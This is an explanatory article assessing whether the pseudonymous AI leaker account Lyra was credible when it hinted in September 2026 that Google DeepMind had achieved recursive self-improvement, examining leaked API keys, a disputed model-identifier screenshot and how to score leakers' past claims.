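# The AI leaker account Lyra and its record before the September 2026 post about Google DeepMind

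## The post of 11 September 2026 and the world of AI leakers

Lyra (@lyraxana) is a pseudonymous X account that posts leaks about AI companies. On 11 September 2026 it posted "huge congRatulationS Indeed! @GoogleDeepMind", addressing the Google laboratory that builds the Gemini models. Many readers took this as a hint that the laboratory had achieved recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which each generation of AI systems improves the next. Google had not announced this. Within two days news outlets in Ukraine and China had reported the hint, and people on X wanted to know who ran the account and whether it had been right before.

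### The wording of the post

The hint is in the capital letters. Lyra began the sentence with a small h but capitalised the fifth and last letters of "congratulations" and the first letter of "indeed", which together spell RSI. The spelling "congRatulationS" is hard to type by accident, and Андрусяк (2026), in *Штучний інтелект Google міг створити розумнішу версію самого себе*, an article for the Ukrainian outlet Focus, reported that many users spotted the letters and took them for a reference to a breakthrough. X encodes the time of posting in every post's number, and this post's number, taken from the link in the article, gives 19:21 UTC, shortly after noon in California.

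Taken literally, the message only congratulates Google DeepMind. It contains no model, result or date, and leaves open what the congratulations are for. To arrive at the rumour, a reader has to assume that the letters stand for recursive self-improvement, that the laboratory has achieved it rather than made progress towards it, and that Lyra learned this from inside the company. These are natural assumptions to make about an account that posts leaks, but Lyra could have disowned any of them later without contradicting the post.

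One later remark by Lyra bears on the last of them. The account wrote that people should read Google's official blog and look at the gaps between the latest releases of Flash, Google's line of smaller and faster Gemini models, and that RSI was by then quite obvious. If the hint was based only on this, Lyra had leaked nothing and was drawing a conclusion from public material. But the account also claimed, the same evening, to have had API keys that reached Google's internal models, so the remark does not establish what the congratulations were based on.

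### First reactions

The remark about the blog comes from 新智元 (Xinzhiyuan)'s *谷歌DeepMind，已经破解RSI?* (roughly, "Google DeepMind: has it already cracked RSI?"), published on 13 September 2026, which is also the fullest early account of how people received the post. According to Xinzhiyuan, the post quickly drew more than a thousand likes. Half of the people replying asked what inside information Lyra had, and the other half were trying to find out who Lyra was. The halves are presumably not literal, but they suggest that much of the audience had no settled opinion of the account.

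A thousand likes is a modest number on X, and other accounts did much to spread the story. Xinzhiyuan credits one of them, ChrisGPT, with making it take off. ChrisGPT attached a Business Insider article of 9 September, which reported that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin was unhappy with the pace of work on Gemini and was pressing staff to concentrate on RSI. Another account, Chubby, was still speculating about the rumour when Dario Amodei, head of the rival company Anthropic, announced that RSI had begun to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic. Chubby took this as a sign that the rumour about Google was true, but the inference is weak. A remark about an industry-wide trend gives little information about a particular achievement at one company, and none about whether Lyra had a source there.

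The claim also became stronger as it spread. Андрусяк's article appeared less than 21 hours after the post, under a title that translates roughly as "Google's AI may have created a smarter version of itself", which is much more definite than the post's "RSI". The text under the title is more careful and notes that Google had not officially claimed RSI. It also introduces Lyra as an authoritative insider but mentions no earlier leak to support that description.

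### What people mean by RSI

Readers could decode the capitals so quickly because the abbreviation was widely used that summer. *RSI Is the New AGI*, whose title compares RSI with the older catchphrase "artificial general intelligence", traces the abbreviation's sudden popularity on social media to an Anthropic report on how much AI had raised the output of the company's own software engineers. In early September the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) remarked that it was apparently "RSI day" at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and that one of the company's two new pieces on the subject did not spell out the acronym.

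Google in particular had been talking about recursive self-improvement (RSI). In *Google DeepMind Exec Says Unprecedented Capex Is Actually a Bet On 'RSI'*, Efrati reported that Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, called RSI a "key part of the investment thesis" behind the industry's enormous capital spending. Eight days before Lyra's post, Shao (2026) reported in the Fortune article *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* that Google said it was getting close to RSI, even as it fell further behind its rivals in the largest and most capable models.

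But people mean different things by the term, and whether Lyra's hint was startling or old news depends on which meaning is used. It helps to separate a weak, a middle and a strong sense.

In the weak sense of RSI, AI assists the researchers who build the next AI. Willison's definition, "when AI systems help train their successors", is broad enough to cover this. Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* similarly quotes Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, as saying that RSI "in the broadest sense" is already happening. According to the article, Anthropic's model Claude was writing about 70% to 90% of the code that the company used to develop future models. Google DeepMind had already reported in 2025 that one of its models had made its own training more efficient. If Lyra meant RSI in the weak sense, the hint was true and had been for a long time.

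In the middle sense, automated loops evaluate and refine models under human direction. Software tests a model, uses the results to change it, and tests it again, for many rounds, without a person having to start each one. People still choose the loop's goal and decide whether to trust the results. Google had publicly described something of this kind nine days before the post. In a sentence that Xinzhiyuan quotes in Chinese, Doshi and Popa (2026) wrote in *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* that long-running loops of AI agents (models that carry out many steps of a task on their own) had sped up progress on the new models. The loops were meant to recursively evaluate and refine the underlying models. Xinzhiyuan joked that Google had perhaps already achieved recursive self-improvement and had used it to raise Gemini's version number by 0.1. The joke has a point, since a recursive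 loop can still produce modest gains.

In the strong sense, the loop runs without people. In June 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic described the possibility of each version of Claude building the next "without human involvement", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). This possibility leads people to talk of an "intelligence explosion", an idea from the 1960s in which machines design better machines, which design better ones in turn. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) summarises a survey in which 23 of 25 AI experts thought that automating AI research could lead to one.

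As of August 2026 no company had got that far, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). Humans still chose the research goals, validated the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure. Axios defines "full" RSI as AI repeatedly helping to build more powerful successors with "minimal human guidance", which is slightly less strict than requiring no human involvement. The line between the middle and the strong sense is therefore blurry in practice, because it depends on how much checking and steering people still do, which outsiders can rarely see.

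Some uses of the term fit none of these. Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* applies it to models that keep learning after their developers finish training them. In this sense, a single model changes over time, and no person or machine has to be building a successor.

Lyra's three letters, RSI, fit any of these senses, but much of the excitement was about the strong one. Андрусяк, for example, describes RSI as something that so far exists as a theoretical concept and a subject of safety research. That description would make no sense for coding assistants or the loops on Google's blog. Readers who took the post that way read into it the one version of the claim that would have been historic, though nothing in the wording favoured that version.

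### Some technical terms

The arguments that followed the post involve a few terms from software.

A checkpoint is a saved version of a model during or after its training, and companies never release most of theirs. An API is the interface that software uses to send requests to a company's models. An API key is a secret string that identifies the caller and determines which models they can reach. A model identifier is the technical name under which an API lists a model. One example is "rsi-model-liverl-le", which appeared in a screenshot that an account called Lentils posted a few hours after Lyra's message.

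An employee's key may give access to models that a customer's key does not, and its holder may be able to see the identifiers of unreleased checkpoints. An identifier is a name that someone at the company gave a model, and it can be a poor description of what the model does.

### How a leak travels on X

On 19 August 2026, three weeks before the post, Axios' *We're waiting for AI models like they're Taylor Swift albums* described how such rumours spread. A rumour might begin with a leaker, an account that publishes non-public information about AI companies. One example is "leo", whom Axios calls reliable and who then had more than 34,000 followers and a channel on the chat service Discord for discussing the leaks. Next, the leak is picked up by an aggregator, an account that spreads other people's leaks and rumours without a source of its own, such as Chubby, which is run by Kim Isenberg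 and had more than 130,000 followers. A writer, investor or chief executive then adds speculation to the aggregator's post, and before long the timeline is full of theories whose origin is hard to find.

In this example, the aggregator has nearly four times as many followers as the leaker. Most people will therefore see a leak second-hand, often without the original wording. The size of the account that shares it is a sign of how many people the leak will reach, but very little evidence of whether it is accurate. Lyra's post spread in much the same way, and Chubby was involved in both cases.

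The other accounts in the article work in different ways. TestingCatalog, with 73,000 followers, posts about unreleased models and product features. Tibor Blaho, with 39,400, shares what he finds by reverse engineering, or taking software apart to see what is in it. Other people with the same software may be able to look for what he found, which followers cannot do when an account passes on what an unnamed person has told it.

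Axios also reports several other rumours from that week. One was that Anthropic was testing a successor to its model Fable 5 on some users' accounts. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, theorised that Anthropic had finished training a model named Mythos 2 and was using it to train Mythos 3, so rumours about one AI system helping to make the next were already circulating when Lyra posted. A post by an OpenAI employee about the company's coding tool also led people to guess at the release date of another model, some of them using numerology. Readers in that mood would find RSI in a line of oddly placed capitals whether or not there was much behind them. Axios cautions that the rumour mill is "noisy and sometimes wrong".

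Axios does not name Lyra. Its article does not try to list every leaker, so the omission counts neither for nor against the account. Axios calls leo "reliable", but that description does not extend to Lyra, because each leaker has different sources and one leaker's successes do not predict another's.

Lyra's September post included none of the evidence found in some leaks, such as a screenshot or a line of code, and it made no claim that could later prove false. Anyone deciding how seriously to take it on the evening of 11 September could judge only the source: who Lyra was, what the account could plausibly see inside Google, and how its earlier statements had turned out.

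## Who Lyra is and what access the account claimed

Very little about Lyra is public. Xinzhiyuan calls it a "leak account" and does not say who runs it, when it started or how many people followed it. Lyra's claims about its access come from a few posts around the time of the hint, mainly a public message to a Google employee.

### The account

| Question | Answer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Name and handle | "lyra", @lyraxana | Stated by the account |
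| What it posts | Leaks about AI companies | Reported by others |
| Is it an insider? | Yes, according to the Focus article | Reported by others, without support |
| Source inside Google | API keys from Google DeepMind staff | Stated by the account |
| Extent of access | More than 1,000 internal checkpoints | Stated by the account |
| Employer | – | Unknown |
| Date of the first post | – | Unknown |
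| Followers in September 2026 | – | Unknown |
| Who writes the posts | – | Unknown |

X shows a joining date and a follower count on every profile. Lyra's current follower count includes people who followed the account because of the hint. The joining date doesn't establish how long Lyra has been posting leaks, because an account can exist for years before its owner starts posting them.

The Focus article uses the word "insider", but in the posts that Xinzhiyuan reproduces, Lyra claims to have had keys from Google DeepMind's staff and does not claim to work there. In a message to Google, Lyra refers to "your" infrastructure, as an outsider would, but this is weak evidence because an employee in hiding would have good reason to write the same way. Xinzhiyuan calls Lyra "he" without explaining why, and one person or several could run the account.

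The name does not help identify who runs the account either. Lyra is an ordinary first name, so the fact that someone called Lyra works in AI would not connect them to the account. Searches also tend to return results for Lyria, a music-generation model described on Google DeepMind's product page, *Lyria 3.5*. The model has no known connection with the leaks.

### The message to Logan Kilpatrick

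Logan Kilpatrick heads Google AI Studio, where developers get API keys for Gemini. He had been defending Google on X that same week. When the AI researcher Ethan Mollick wrote that Google no longer had a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable in the industry, Kilpatrick replied publicly, according to IT之家's *谷歌没前沿模型？* (2026), a Chinese news report of 10 September. This made Kilpatrick an obvious person to write to for an account that wanted a public reaction from Google.

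After Lentils posted the screenshot with "rsi-model-liverl-le", Lyra told Kilpatrick that there was no need to take back all of Google DeepMind's API keys out of fear of Lyra. Lyra said that Google's infrastructure had deeper security flaws and that Kilpatrick could simply get in touch. Xinzhiyuan gives the message in Chinese, so the exact wording is uncertain, but the sense is clear. Lyra then added that the keys came from Google DeepMind employees and could reach more than 1,000 internal checkpoints. Lentils joined in with a jeer about smelling fear. Xinzhiyuan mentions no reply from Kilpatrick and writes that Google and DeepMind had said nothing.

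Google has not publicly confirmed that it withdrew any keys because of Lyra, or that Lyra ever had any. Xinzhiyuan states as fact that Google urgently took back a batch of keys that night, but it cites nobody at Google, and the only visible basis for the claim is Lyra's own message. A retelling of the report on the portal China.com repeats the claim and adds that no further official statement followed. The word "further" could suggest that Google had made an earlier statement, which Xinzhiyuan's original report rules out.

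Lyra could not easily have known everything in the message. People whose keys stop working cannot tell from that alone whether Google has revoked all of DeepMind's keys. The motive, fear of Lyra, is a guess unless someone at Google told them.

The remark about employees is also vague, because keys can "come from" an employee who hands them over on purpose, leaves them somewhere by mistake, or has them stolen. The difference matters for judging the hint, since an employee who cooperates with a leaker can explain what the models are for, while a careless one provides only a working key.

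One model can have many checkpoints, so the 1,000 checkpoints are not necessarily 1,000 secret models. A large laboratory could plausibly have that many with only a handful of distinct projects. Lyra published no list of the checkpoints, at least none that Xinzhiyuan mentions, and did not describe the deeper security flaws.

### What an insider could know

There are four obvious ways for a leaker to learn about an unreleased Google model. They can have a source inside the company, find an exposed key, watch the places where models are tested in public, or draw conclusions from what Google publishes.

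A source inside the company can potentially tell a leaker the most. On 1 September 2026, *Right on Cue, Google Is Reportedly on the Verge of Shipping* (Pearl, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal story in which unnamed insiders discussed Gemini 3.8 Flash. The story gave the model's name, its codename "Skimaki" and a possible release as early as the next day, and described the model as part of a turn towards coding. Google released it on 2 September. So people at Google, or close to it, were giving outsiders accurate information less than two weeks before Lyra's hint.

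The Business Insider article that helped spread the rumour drew on current and former employees, who talked about more than products. Xinzhiyuan repeats some of what they said. Sergey Brin worked from a converted kitchen at headquarters, next to the head of Google DeepMind, and had given the Gemini team a way to get chips outside the usual process. One employee said the kitchen existed to get around company politics. Details like these, which a list of models wouldn't include, explain what the company is trying to do and who decides.

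But insiders differ in what they know. Someone who trains a model can say how much of the work people still do. Someone in another department may have seen a codename or heard a rumour, and could pass it on in good faith but get the important part wrong. A newspaper's reporters normally know which kind of insider they are talking to, while Lyra's readers had no way to know whether there was an insider at all.

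### What an exposed key would show

Lyra's story about keys is more plausible because outsiders had already found working keys to Google's models, including some of Google's own. The security company Truffle Security published the finding in February 2026. Leon's *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* explains how this happened. For years Google told developers that keys for services such as Google Maps were not secret, because they only identified a project for purposes like billing. Developers therefore put them on public web pages. If somebody later turned on Gemini for the same project, the old keys could start to work for Gemini too, and Google did not warn the developer.

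Truffle Security searched an archive of public web pages from November 2025 and found 2,863 live keys with this problem. Their owners included large financial institutions, security companies and Google. One of Google's keys had been on the website of a Google product since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed. The researchers tested it and got back a list of available models. Willison (2026) wrote on 26 February that several of the keys belonged to Google.

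Truffle Security reported the problem on 21 November 2025, and Google replied four days later that the system was working as intended. Google changed its position in early December, after the researchers sent examples from Google's own infrastructure, and soon began to block the exposed keys from accessing Gemini. On 2 February 2026 it was still working on the underlying cause.

This makes it plausible that an outsider could have a working Google key without breaking into anything or knowing anyone at the company. It is weaker support for the claim about 1,000 checkpoints. Leon describes the Google key as giving access to the company's "internal Gemini", but the test in the article produced only a list of available models, and Leon does not say that any of them were unreleased. Google had also been blocking keys of this kind for about nine months by the time of Lyra's message. Lyra claimed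 to have had a key that a DeepMind employee used for everyday work. Such a key would be more likely to reach internal checkpoints, but Truffle Security's finding does not show that one had leaked.

The finding also suggests that the withdrawal, if there was one, may have been routine blocking of leaked keys. By February Google had an internal system for discovering leaked keys and had announced that it would block them by default when someone used them with Gemini. A key could therefore stop working on the night of 11 September without anyone at Google having read Lyra's posts. Even if Google did react to the posts, it would have had good reason to disable leaked keys whatever models they gave access to, so the withdrawal would not be evidence about RSI.

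Unauthorized access can also involve both inside help and weak security. In April 2026 Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that a handful of people in a private Discord chat had got into Anthropic's Mythos on the day it was publicly announced. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous to release. One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group combined that person's access with leaked knowledge of the company's habits. This is the closest known parallel to Lyra's account. It shows that small groups of outsiders can reach a leading laboratory's restricted models, but it concerns another company and is not evidence that Lyra did the same at Google.

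### What anyone could see

A leaker may need no special access. Arena is a public website where people compare the answers of different models, often without knowing which model wrote which answer. In September 2026 a model appeared there under the label "gemini-3.8-flash", and many users decided it was the unreleased Gemini 4 Pro. 新智元's *Gemini 4 Pro首测夯爆了！谷歌偷偷杀回第一* (2026), another Xinzhiyuan report, describes how the model built an animated mechanical butterfly in ten minutes, a task that took Anthropic's Fable about half an hour. Six days later, 田 (2026), in *轮到谷歌踩油门了！Gemini 4泄漏、TPU上天、工程师因「太快」辞职*, joked that people had lost count of the suspected Gemini 4 Pro checkpoints on the site. A user called Lumina had asked two of them to draw a pelican on a bicycle, and got a bright cartoon from one and something closer to an engineering sketch from the other.

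A leaker can learn from tests like these that Google is probably trying out something new, how fast it is and what it does well. The leaker can't see how Google trained it and may not learn its name, since the users' theory in this case was that the label was false.

Lyra could have based the hint on inference from public pages, which requires even less access. The gaps between Flash releases, which Lyra later mentioned, were short. According to Xinzhiyuan, Gemini 3.8 Flash was the third Flash version in six weeks and came less than three weeks after the previous one. Google DeepMind staff had also discussed RSI in public. Yao Shunyu called the release a small step for the model but a huge leap for RSI. Sicong Jiang, who works on RSI agents there, said that this was what it looked like when the RSI flywheel began to compound. Anyone who had read these remarks could have congratulated Google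 DeepMind on RSI nine days later, knowing that its researchers were excited but little about how much of the work people were still doing.

In the message to Kilpatrick, Lyra claimed to have keys to internal checkpoints, which public pages could not have provided. Lyra's word is the only direct support for this claim.

### A list of models

A leaker can learn little about internal models even from a genuine list of their names. *Google Gemini 4新模型代號曝光！命名來自元素週期表；傳籌備Ultra旗艦模型* (2026), an article in Taiwan's Liberty Times (自由時報), reported that the names Gluon, Krypton, Cobalt, Helium and Ultra appeared in December 2026 in leaked code and test information about Google's Gemini 4 family. Its headline says the names come from the periodic table, but only three of the five do. People online guessed from the word "Ultra" that the model was meant to compete with Anthropic's best, but names like "Krypton"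 and "Cobalt" don't give even that kind of hint.

If everything Lyra told Kilpatrick was true, Lyra could have read the names of more than 1,000 checkpoints, and could perhaps have sent questions to some of them and compared the answers. This would be real inside information, enough to predict that Google was preparing a certain model. But if one of the names contained "rsi", Lyra would still have had to guess what the letters meant. The model might be the product of an automated loop, a tool for researchers trying to build one, or a failed experiment.

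Talking to the model would not show whether Google had achieved RSI in the strong sense either, because a model can give good answers however much human work went into it. Someone would need to know which changes the software had proposed, which of them people had chosen or approved, and whether the next model was better as a result. The people running the project would know this, and their experiment records might show it. In the posts that Xinzhiyuan reproduces, Lyra claimed to have keys from Google DeepMind's staff, but did not claim to have seen such records or that anyone working on the project had explained it.

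## What Lyra had claimed before, and how to check it

People can trust a leaker whose sources they don't know if enough of the leaker's earlier claims came true. Searches find no claims that Lyra made before 11 September 2026, so Lyra has no record to judge yet. The method for judging one is still useful, because old posts may surface and are easy to score too generously.

### How to score a leak

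1. Copy the exact wording of the post and note its date.
2. Write down what would make the claim true before looking up what happened.
3. Find the outcome in the company's own announcement.
4. Score the name, the date and the capability separately, each as right, partly right, wrong, unresolved or uncheckable.
5. Note how easily someone without a source could have guessed it.
6. Allow for deleted posts, and look for misses as hard as for hits.

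The second step matters most for vague claims. Suppose a leaker had said in August that OpenAI's next model, Astra, would be the best in the world. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls it the world's most intelligent model. But in the results listed there, Astra scores 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 65.7. Astra is ahead on most of the other tests for which OpenAI lists both models. The leak could therefore count as right, partly right or wrong, and people who choose the criterion afterwards will tend to choose one that fits their opinion of the leaker.

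Each part of a claim needs its own score because a source may know one part and not another. For example, someone who sees a list of models learns their names but not their release dates. A claim is "unresolved" if it could still turn out true or false, and "uncheckable" if no public fact could settle it, as with a claim that people inside a company are "excited".

Some results in the same announcement were much easier to guess than others. On GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions, Astra scored 96.0% and its predecessor 94.6%, a small improvement that was easy to predict. On ARC-AGI-3, which puts models in unfamiliar environments that they have to work out for themselves, Astra scored 99.9%, and the only Claude model with a listed result scored 30.2%. A leaker who had predicted a score above 90% on that test would have deserved much more credit.

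Predictions of release dates vary in the same way. Google was releasing Flash models so often that an account with no source could have predicted another one "soon" and probably been right, but predicting the exact day would have been harder.

### An example: leo and the release of Astra

On 6 August 2026 the leaker leo said that OpenAI would launch Astra in the week of 10 August. On 19 August people were still trying to guess the date, according to Axios. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, 18 days after the end of the week leo had predicted. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) and Willison's blog post *GPT‑6 Astra* (2026) both give the release date.

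| Part | leo's claim | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Astra | GPT-6 Astra | Right |
| Date | Week of 10 August | 3 September | Wrong |
| Capability | None | – | Nothing to score |

The name is weaker evidence than it seems. It was widely known among people who follow AI on X by 19 August, and leo deserves credit for it only if it was not already circulating on 6 August.

The date is wrong however "launch" is defined. Only a limited set of organizations got access on 3 September, and OpenAI promised the model to paying ChatGPT users "over the coming days", so counting from the wider release makes the miss longer. But leo may have had a good source. Axios reports that OpenAI had slowed the release to add safety tests, after finding that Astra's hacking abilities could reach the company's "critical" threshold. If OpenAI had originally planned to launch in the week of 10 August,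 leo was right about the plan. Axios does not give the original date, so this is a guess.

It is best to keep the score at "wrong" and note the delay next to it. Companies often postpone models. Xinzhiyuan writes that Google delayed its new flagship by two months because the model was not good enough at coding. If every delay excuses a missed date, a leaker can never be wrong about dates. But a missed date is weaker evidence against a source than a wrong name, because a company can change its plan after the source has described it correctly.

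In the same article of 19 August, three days after the predicted week had ended, Axios called leo reliable and did not mention the prediction. The description may well be fair overall, and one miss does not refute it. But a reader who relied on it would not have learned of the miss, so the sixth step is necessary.

### Lyra's earlier claims

A similar table can't be made for Lyra, because searches turned up no claim by the account from before 11 September, right or wrong. The searches covered the web and news sites, combining Lyra's name with leaks about Google, Gemini, Claude and GPT and with the identifier "rsi-model-liverl-le". They also covered the account's handle and AI newsletters, including Zvi Mowshowitz's.

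The searches did not cover X itself, where any older posts would be. Lyra may have posted leaks for months without a newsletter or news site picking them up. In its coverage of the hint, Xinzhiyuan calls Lyra a leak account, which suggests earlier leaks, but it gives no example. A past success would have made its story stronger, so the omission is a slight reason to doubt that Lyra had a famous one, though it doesn't suggest that Lyra had been wrong.

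Lyra's remarks about Google's blog and about API keys came after the hint, so they weren't part of Lyra's record when readers first saw the hint. Lentils' screenshot and the summer's other rumours don't belong in that record either, unless somebody finds an earlier post in which Lyra made the same claim.

Anyone with an X account can look for such posts by searching X for "from:lyraxana until:2026-09-11". This should bring up posts from before that day, though the search can miss some. Deleted posts will not appear, but people may have quoted them in replies, and the Internet Archive may have saved copies. A saved page is better evidence than a screenshot, which is easy to fake. If only the link to a post survives, that is enough to date the post.

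Until someone does this and finds something, Lyra's record is neither good nor bad. Having no known hits doesn't suggest that an account is unreliable, as ten known misses would. A new account can have an excellent source, and an account of any age can post an invented leak. Readers on 11 September had to treat Lyra as they would any unfamiliar account that posts leaks.

### Why a short list would prove little

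Even if a few old posts turn up, they may not settle much. Suppose, purely as an invented example, that Lyra had made five checkable claims and four were right. That looks like a success rate of 80%, but with so few claims luck plays a large part. If an account is right with probability *p* each time, the chance that it gets at least four out of five right is

5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵.

An account that is right half the time has a 6/32 chance, or about 19%, of getting at least four out of five claims right. Among a hundred such accounts, about 19 would do at least this well, including about three with perfect records, and people would notice and follow those accounts.

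A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that fit the record reasonably well. For four hits in five claims, it runs from about 28% to a little over 99%, so the account could be wrong most of the time or almost never. At the lower end, the chance of four or more hits is 2.5%, and at the upper end, the chance of four or fewer is 2.5% (1 − *p*⁵ = 0.025, where *p* is the true success rate). With 40 right out of 50, which is also 80%, the interval shrinks to roughly 66% to 90%. With no claims, as for Lyra now, it runs from 0% to 100%.

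The calculation assumes that the list is complete and that the claims are independent. If two wrong claims had been deleted, the full record would be four out of seven, or 57%, instead of four out of five. And if all five claims came from one leaked document about one model, they would be closer to one success than to four, and would be weak evidence that the leaker could get another document.

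## How much the record could say about recursive self-improvement

If somebody found Lyra's old posts and they contained twenty correct model names and release dates, that would be good evidence that Lyra could see lists of Google's models or knew people who knew the schedule. It would be much weaker evidence that Google DeepMind had achieved recursive self-improvement (RSI). A model name can usually be checked against the company's announcement, but whether the company has achieved RSI is a judgement about what a whole system of models, software and people does, and two employees who know the same facts could disagree about it.

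Lyra would not have needed a source to claim RSI in the weak or middle sense, because Google had already published that AI helped with its research and that automated loops refined its models. In the strong sense, the loop runs without people, so a source would have to know how much of the work people still did. Getting model names right would not show that Lyra could find this out.

A good record on names would still make it less likely that Lyra invented the hint outright. But Lyra could have made an honest mistake. Someone with real access might see the letters "rsi" in a name, know that the company is pursuing recursive self-improvement, and conclude that it has succeeded.

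Nobody could have had a record of correct claims about recursive self-improvement (RSI) in the strong sense. Axios had reported in August that no company had reached full RSI, so anyone who had announced it before then was wrong. By contrast, a leaker can build a record on Flash models because Google releases several a year.

### The screenshot from Lentils

Another account, Lentils, posted the closest thing to a document that night, a screenshot of what looks like a reply from Google's API. According to Xinzhiyuan, the reply lists a model with the identifier "rsi-model-liverl-le" and the display name "RSI Model LiveRL LE". It also gives limits of 1,048,576 tokens for input and 65,536 for output. Tokens are the pieces of text, often shorter than a word, that models process.

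Lentils asked people to imagine that Google DeepMind had something with that name, along with ten dedicated training slots called "rsi-model-liverl-ns-xx" and numbered 00 to 09. This wording stops short of asserting that the model was real and, like Lyra's capitals, makes it easier to back away from the claim later. Xinzhiyuan takes the ten slots from Lentils' text and does not describe them as part of the screenshot, so they have even less support than the model.

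Nobody independent had verified the screenshot when Xinzhiyuan wrote about it. Xinzhiyuan says the name could be an internal test name or a prank, and notes that the token limits match those of existing Gemini models. The technology site tbreak, drawing on Google DeepMind's description of Gemini 3.8 Flash, lists that model's limits as 1 million tokens in and 64K out, the usual roundings of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) and 65,536 (2¹⁶).

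A real internal model built on Gemini would probably have these limits. A fake probably would too, because the easiest way to make one is to request the list of public models with an ordinary key and change a name before taking the screenshot. The match is therefore little evidence of whether the model was real.

Even a genuine screenshot would show only a label, which may describe just what the project was meant to achieve. Xinzhiyuan is therefore wrong to conclude that, if the screenshot is real, the first model in history to be trained by another model is already running in Google's data centre. The ten numbered slots, if they exist, suggest experiments at least as much as a finished system, since people often number training runs to compare attempts.

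The rest of the name may be evidence against the strong sense of recursive self-improvement. Xinzhiyuan found no official explanation of "LiveRL", but reports that most people on X read it as "live reinforcement learning". Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results, and "live" would mean that the training continues while people use the model. In January Demis Hassabis, then the head of Google DeepMind, had told Axios that the company was looking into models that keep learning in everyday use after their training ends. If people on X read the name correctly, the model probably belonged to research of this kind, and a model that keeps learning is not necessarily building a successor.

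Internal names sometimes leak. KrebsOnSecurity (2025), the website of the security journalist Brian Krebs, reported that an exposed key for xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, gave access to at least 60 private or specially trained models, including one named "research-grok-2p5v-1018". GitGuardian, a company that searches for exposed keys, examined the key and warned xAI. Although its experts could see the name, they wrote only that one of the models appeared to be unreleased.

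Google had a smaller case in June 2025, when a model called KingFall appeared in AI Studio. In *Accessing Gemini KingFall*, a thread on Google's developer forum, kaisong_hu recalled that it was there for about 20 minutes, and a reply said Google had never officially announced it. These cases make it more believable that Lentils had found a real name, but they give no reason to think the name described an achievement.

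### Whether the two accounts were independent

If Lentils found the model without Lyra's help, the screenshot would be a second piece of evidence. The screenshot would add little if Lyra had supplied it, and nothing if Lentils had faked it after reading the hint. Xinzhiyuan does not explain how Lentils got the reply from the API. Lentils joined in when Lyra taunted Google about the keys, so the two accounts were at least following the same conversation.

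The order of events is also uncertain. Xinzhiyuan says Lentils posted the screenshot a few hours after the hint, and that Lyra then messaged Logan Kilpatrick about the keys. But the post number of that message, which Андрусяк links to, dates it to 20:40 UTC, only 79 minutes after the hint. So either Lentils posted the screenshot sooner than Xinzhiyuan thought, or Lyra complained about the keys before the screenshot appeared. If Lyra complained first, the screenshot cannot have made Google withdraw the keys. The exact time of Lentils' post would settle the question, but Xinzhiyuan doesn't give it.

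Some people took the withdrawal of the keys as a sign that the screenshot was real. But according to Андрусяк, Kilpatrick replied under Lyra's post that he had no idea which API keys it was about. He may not have known or may not have wanted to say, but his reply doesn't confirm anything.

Lentils' record is as hard to judge as Lyra's. Xinzhiyuan mentions no earlier leaks by the account. An account called lentils80, probably the same one, appears in a list of accounts attached to a summary of AI news from before GPT-6 Astra's release. The summary covers rumours about several unreleased models, including two identified as "claude-melon-eap" and "claude-marshmallow-eap", but doesn't connect any of the rumours to Lentils. At most, this suggests that Lentils was already involved in discussions of unreleased models.

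### What observers could already read

Much of what made the rumour believable was public before Lyra posted. Most importantly, on 2 September Doshi and Popa described agentic loops "designed to recursively evaluate and refine" the new Gemini models. The company was describing its own work, so this is better evidence than anything Lyra or Lentils posted.

Doshi and Popa do not say how much the loops contributed, what they changed, or what people did in the meantime. They credit the gains in coding and reasoning to "a number of innovations" but name only one, training in cybersecurity. They also explain that 3.8 Flash "works harder" than its predecessor, taking extra reasoning steps and calling tools repeatedly, which sometimes uses more tokens. Some of the improvement therefore came from letting the model do more work on each task, which does not require self-improvement.

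Xinzhiyuan first translates the sentence about the loops accurately, but later in the article it says Google stated outright that loops are recursively "distilling" models. In machine learning, distillation usually means training one model on the outputs of another, which Doshi and Popa did not mention. The later version also drops the word "designed", and so presents what the loops were meant to do as something they already do.

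Some people noticed the sentence, although Xinzhiyuan wrote that hardly anyone took it seriously because Google had buried it in an announcement of a minor model. On 3 September the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, which later republished Xinzhiyuan's article, ran a headline calling the new models a big step towards RSI. The trade publication Techzine also repeated Google's statement about the loops. By 11 September, someone who read AI news could easily have connected Google with RSI.

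Reports about Sergey Brin also suggested that Google was turning towards RSI. According to Xinzhiyuan, Reuters reported in August that Google's co-founder wanted the company to catch up with its rivals and was moving resources towards RSI. He had already urged Google DeepMind to speed up at a staff meeting in April. On 9 September, Business Insider reported that Brin was dissatisfied and had an office in the kitchen. One former employee said that he wanted to run Gemini like a start-up, and another called him a firm believer in RSI. By 13 September the story had appeared in Brazil, where *Sergey Brin transforma microcozinha em centro de comando da corrida de IA* (Fraga, 2026) described his return to daily work with researchers as a profound change in Google's strategy.

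These reports show what Brin wanted. They make it more likely that Google was working hard on RSI and would eventually make progress. But two days before the hint, Business Insider reported that Brin was unhappy with Gemini's progress and still had to press his staff to concentrate on RSI. That is hard to reconcile with Google having just achieved RSI in the strong sense. Brin had also started a programme to record how some employees wrote code and to train Gemini on the data, which suggests that Google still needed human programmers to teach its model.

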